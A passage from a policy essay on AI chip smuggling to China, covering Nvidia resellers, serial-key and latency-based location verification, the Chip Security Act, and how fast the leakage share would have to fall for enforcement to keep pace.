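| Khan network | One network | Years of work | Hard | High after Libya gave up its records | Governments | None for Libya | Permanent in Libya, small in Iran |
| Computers for the Soviet bloc | A few makers, 300 trading firms | High per machine | Moderate | Some, through repairs | Soviet state | Slow copies | Supercomputers kept out |
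| Electronics for Russia | Many | About $1,100 for one supplier | Easy | Brand only | Arms makers | Chinese goods, for some uses | Prices up 25–90 percent |
| Nvidia chips | One main designer, many resellers | $500,000 a server | Easy for brokers, unclear for large buyers | A secret key in each chip | AI developers, some state bodies | Huawei chips, rented machines | Too early to know |

The effects of enforcement lasted longest where a few people did work that others could not quickly take over, such as Australia's heroin importers and Khan's engineers. Cocaine traffickers, Yemeni boat crews and Hong Kong trading companies were easier to replace, and their trades continued despite many seizures.

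Having few suppliers wasn't enough by itself to make interdiction work. Methamphetamine's ingredients came from a handful of factories, but laboratories switched to another legal tablet. When Russia lost access to the world's leading makers of machine tools, it bought Chinese tools instead. A more determined buyer than Libya, which was already negotiating an end to its isolation, might have looked for another seller after Khan's network collapsed.

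Enforcement doesn't even guarantee a higher price, since cocaine and methamphetamine both became much cheaper over decades of it. The seven earlier campaigns can be used to test the features that might make AI chips easier or harder to control, but they differ in too many ways to establish how much each feature matters.

### One designer and many sellers

Manufacturing is the narrowest point in the supply chain. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets for its Ascend AI processors. Each processor uses two chiplets, so that was enough for a million processors, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. TSMC stopped production for the shell companies as soon as it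 discovered the fraud. This was too late to keep a large number of chiplets from Huawei, but it left Huawei with only China's less advanced factories.

Sales of finished chips are much harder to watch. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the few major distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia isn't liable for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert the chips. A seller must ask questions when there are warning signs, and it may not avoid knowledge by refusing to look.

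Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after the company's ownership passed to a new Singapore firm. Citing the New York Times, McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that this came three weeks after Washington tightened its ban on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

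Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Other Nvidia customers kept supplying it, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in December 2026 that he couldn't recall how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He had once said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He now says he probably became aware of possible smuggling around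 2025. But according to Curi's *Willful blindness* (2026), he maintains that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted no chips.

A dominant supplier is useful to enforcement only if it examines its customers closely. Clifton Pharmaceuticals was also a lawful company at a supply-chain chokepoint, and its tablets reached illegal laboratories until federal agents intervened. Nvidia has less to lose by being strict, because smuggled chips account for only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and in a shortage the company can sell chips it refuses one buyer to another. But a manager with a large order to approve may have different incentives, and some of the people accused in the Super Micro and Keelung cases worked for the sellers.

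### What a serial number can prove

Each advanced AI chip has a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, so investigators can tell one chip from another. In the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly moved serial-number stickers from real servers to replicas. The key is much harder to move because it is embedded in the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then using the key to verify the identity of a powered-on chip, a test a replica can't pass.

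Inspectors also need to know where each chip is supposed to be, but BIS has no central registry of chips. Its export filings list what a company has received over time but not what it still has, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

If BIS had a registry, it could pick chips at random and tell their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a Malaysian company claims to have 2,000 chips but has sent 600 of them to China. Each request has a 30 percent chance of naming a missing chip, so ten requests would expose the company about 97 percent of the time. If only 100 chips were missing, ten requests would expose it about 40 percent of the time.

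The burden on honest owners would be modest, since they already remove chips that fail. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Embassy staff would need training to recognise a replica or a chip with a false serial number. Random requests would also do little about a front company that places one order and disappears.

### How a chip could report its location

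Location verification would let BIS check chips without moving them or sending anyone to see them. It works in three steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, which proves which chip replied.
3. The landmark measures how long the reply took and works out how far away the chip could be.

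Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel from a landmark to a chip and back, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away, or 750 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore that quickly can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

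The method gives a chip's maximum distance, not its position. Network routes are rarely straight, so a chip in its permitted location can seem farther away than it is. Researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres. The chip's reply also doesn't identify who is using it, so the method can't detect a Chinese company that rents the machine remotely.

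Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At the high end, a year of landmarks would cost as much as about 25 B300 servers in the United States.

By early December 2026, some data centres were using a location tool, but no US law required one. Nvidia announced on 30 November that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the software as a way to verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits.

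Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is well under half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2025 alone. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what will happen to companies that refuse. It says the identity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the H100 and H200.

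Congress may require some form of verification. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill at the end of the year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, and a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

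The bill would detect diversion without disabling the chips, so a chip that had already reached Shenzhen would keep running. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A working prototype for the H100 is also evidence that tracking is feasible.

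The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a different objection, that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any added software carries this risk, but designers can reduce it by giving the location feature very limited access to the rest of the chip.

Smugglers can't make a distant chip look closer by slowing down its replies. But a well-resourced opponent could take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and have a computer in Malaysia answer for it. Most smugglers would probably just keep the chip from answering. At first, silence is only weak evidence of smuggling, because chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply either. If the silence continues, BIS can ask the last known owner for an explanation and refuse to license that owner's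 next purchase. If Megaspeed, a repeat buyer, was diverting chips, this could have exposed it well before it had bought 136,000 of them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such systems should aim to make cheating detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspections do. More ambitious designs would measure or limit the computing a chip does. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they can't affect the chips on sale now.

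Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, when it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. Location checks would likewise miss chips that a data centre's owner never registered, even if the data centre passed every check.

### Expensive machines that age quickly

Servers are expensive, so seizures should hurt smugglers, but the more a crackdown raises Chinese prices, the less each lost server matters to those still in business. The cost of servers still keeps out people without capital, because supplying 256 of them takes about $130 million or a customer who will pay in advance.

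A cluster of that size also draws about 3.6 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. This helps inspectors outside China, where a front company needs a believable site, but not inside China, where the buyer has no reason to hide the data centre.

Unlike some of the computers smuggled to the Soviet Union, AI chips don't depend much on their maker for repairs. At the failure rate in the study of 1,056 chips, a cluster of 2,048 would need about nine replacements a year, which its owner could buy in advance.

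In CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, Harithas argues that the machines used to make advanced chips are a better target for controls than the chips themselves. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It sold 53 of its most advanced machines in 2023, at $350 million each. One machine fills 13 truck-sized containers and needs extensive support after the sale. Nvidia shipped more than a million leading-edge chips that year, and 609 fit in a single freight box. Harithas reports far less evidence of smuggling for the machines than for the chips. But chip-making equipment isn't always hard to smuggle. The Soviet Union acquired a great deal of it, though most was far simpler than ASML's machines.

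AI chips also lose value faster than most smuggled goods, such as rifles, for which a nine-month delay makes little difference. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales double in nine months, so a cluster that arrives nine months late is half as large, relative to what competitors are buying, as it would have been on time.

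The 2026 shortage has weakened this advantage too. Even six-year-old A100s became much more expensive in China, because buyers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones. Delay probably hurts developers training the most advanced models more than companies that need computing power to serve existing ones.

### Honest customers, transit countries and Chinese buyers

Smugglers are hard to find because the lawful trade is so large. Suppose 30 of 1,000 orders come from false buyers, and a check flags 90 percent of the false orders and 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 27 false orders and about 49 honest ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged orders will be honest. Officials or sellers could still investigate all 76 in detail, which is easier than boarding every suspicious boat in the Caribbean.

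Stricter checks burden honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, which has a Malaysian office, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now face another layer of compliance. Harithas proposes certifying distributors and carriers in advance, which would spare BIS from chasing each new front company. The November 2026 licence rule goes partway toward this by exempting companies with American headquarters.

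Transit countries can cooperate more on AI chips than they have on drugs or sanctions. Singapore has charged three men over a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips from Dell and Super Micro. The servers then went to Malaysia. Hong Kong, by contrast, doesn't enforce other governments' sanctions against Russia's suppliers.

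Washington also has more influence over Malaysia and Singapore than it had over many cocaine transit countries, because data centre operators there want to buy the same chips lawfully. BIS can delay licences for those purchases if either government ignores smuggling. A country with few data centres has less to lose, so it could attract smugglers looking for a new route.

Chinese resellers are beyond the reach of these governments. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces in a search that wasn't exhaustive. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the figures are unreliable. Unlike cocaine dealers in the United States, these sellers don't charge extra to cover the risk of prison, so American enforcement can raise costs only before the chips reach China.

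State backing could make buyers less sensitive to price, as in Russia and Yemen. At the late November quotes, a cluster of 256 B300 servers would cost about $660 million more in China than in the United States. A government might pay that premium for one urgent military project, but it would be less willing to pay an extra $33 billion for fifty such clusters. High prices may therefore limit China's total computing power without keeping chips from the few users the state cares about most.

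BIS has little money compared with this demand. According to Grunewald and Fist, it had about $55 million a year for enforcement, while smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, about 4 percent of SemiAnalysis's $11 billion estimate of the 2026 server trade through Malaysia and Indonesia.

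### How fast the leakage share would have to fall

The amount of computing power smuggled equals total sales multiplied by the leakage share. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the smuggled amount stays steady only if the leakage share falls by 60 percent each year, to 1/2.5 of its previous level. The table starts with sales set at 100 and a leakage share of 3 percent.

| Year | Computing power sold | Amount smuggled if the share stays at 3% | Share needed to hold the amount at 3 |
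|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 250 | 7.5 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 625 | 19 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 1,563 | 47 | 0.19% |

By the fourth year, no more than about one in 520 units of computing power could reach China illegally. But Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold, the smuggled share rose by about a fifth instead of falling.

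Some of the growth in smuggled computing power comes from more powerful chips, so the number of chips rises more slowly. The average smuggled chip was about 1.8 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2024. If that continued, enforcement would have to cut the number of smuggled chips by about 45 percent a year to hold their total computing power steady.

Whether a steady amount is the right goal depends on the purpose of the controls. If a fixed amount of computing power is enough to build something dangerous, even a steady flow adds to the stock each year. If the aim is to keep China behind the United States, it may be acceptable for a constant share of computing power to leak, because smuggled supplies would grow no faster than everyone else's. Even this easier goal requires enforcement to catch or deter 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

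### Prevention or a higher price?

Harithas thinks controls on chips can at best raise China's costs in the short run. He believes smuggling networks reappear faster than regulators can blacklist them, so Washington should focus on keeping China from making advanced chips at scale. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would further restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment by banning exports of ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which are less advanced than its extreme ultraviolet ones.

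The other CSIS essay, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, also concludes that controls can't stop every chip. They reject comparisons with the Cold War because restricted goods then were usually large and changed slowly, and the Soviet Union traded little with the West. They are right about the volume of trade, but they overstate the difference in size. A 140-kilogram server isn't easy to conceal, and Soviet buyers also obtained millions of Western integrated circuits.

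Russia's experience supports the CSIS paper, because Russian arms makers paid more for parts but kept producing weapons. Australia's heroin shortage and Khan's undelivered centrifuge rotors are evidence that enforcement can do more than raise costs. In the chip trade, the closest equivalents to the specialists in those cases are large buyers with a real data centre and a supplier's trust. Small brokers are much more like the Hong Kong trading companies.

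Grunewald and Fist are more optimistic, because chip smuggling is recent and governments and companies have not yet tried many promising measures. They propose stricter checks by sellers, location verification and a larger budget for BIS. They also want exporters to notify BIS when they ship controlled chips or transfer ownership. Informants would receive a share of any fine under their proposals. A similar reward programme for financial crime has helped American regulators collect at least $7 billion since 2011. BIS had no such reward to offer the informant in Operation Gatekeeper.

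The 1990s campaign against methamphetamine's ingredients caused a severe shortage, which supports the case for tracking large orders. But traffickers soon found other suppliers, and the Gatekeeper network changed its route after a seizure. These examples suggest that better checks could prevent a lot of smuggling for a while, but they don't show that the reduction would last without further measures.

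Each further reduction may also cost more than the last, as Magliocca and colleagues' model of cocaine trafficking suggests. Suppose 280,000 chips a year reach China, and each new measure costs $50 million and halves the number that still get through. The first measure stops 140,000 chips at about $360 each, and the fourth stops 17,500 at about $2,900 each.

The cost per chip rises eightfold to $2,900, but that is still less than 5 percent of the US price of a B300, so rising costs alone are a weak argument against trying several more measures. It is less certain that each measure would halve the flow, especially after smugglers had adapted to the earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the added delays that every new check would cause for honest buyers.

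Nvidia argues that shutting American suppliers out of China is counterproductive. In his written statement to the House committees, Huang said shutting them out could help Huawei gain scale and spread Chinese technology. He also accepted that national security must determine which sales the government permits. Russia's switch to Chinese machine tools illustrates the risk, because a buyer that is cut off can give a rival manufacturer a guaranteed market.

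But China was trying to replace American chips anyway, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that legal sales wouldn't have changed its plans. Chinese chips also hadn't replaced Nvidia's for most important work. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable AI models with known training hardware that had been built exclusively in China by 2025. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips. At the end of 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were still asking five or six times the American price for a B300 server, so Huawei evidently wasn't yet meeting demand.
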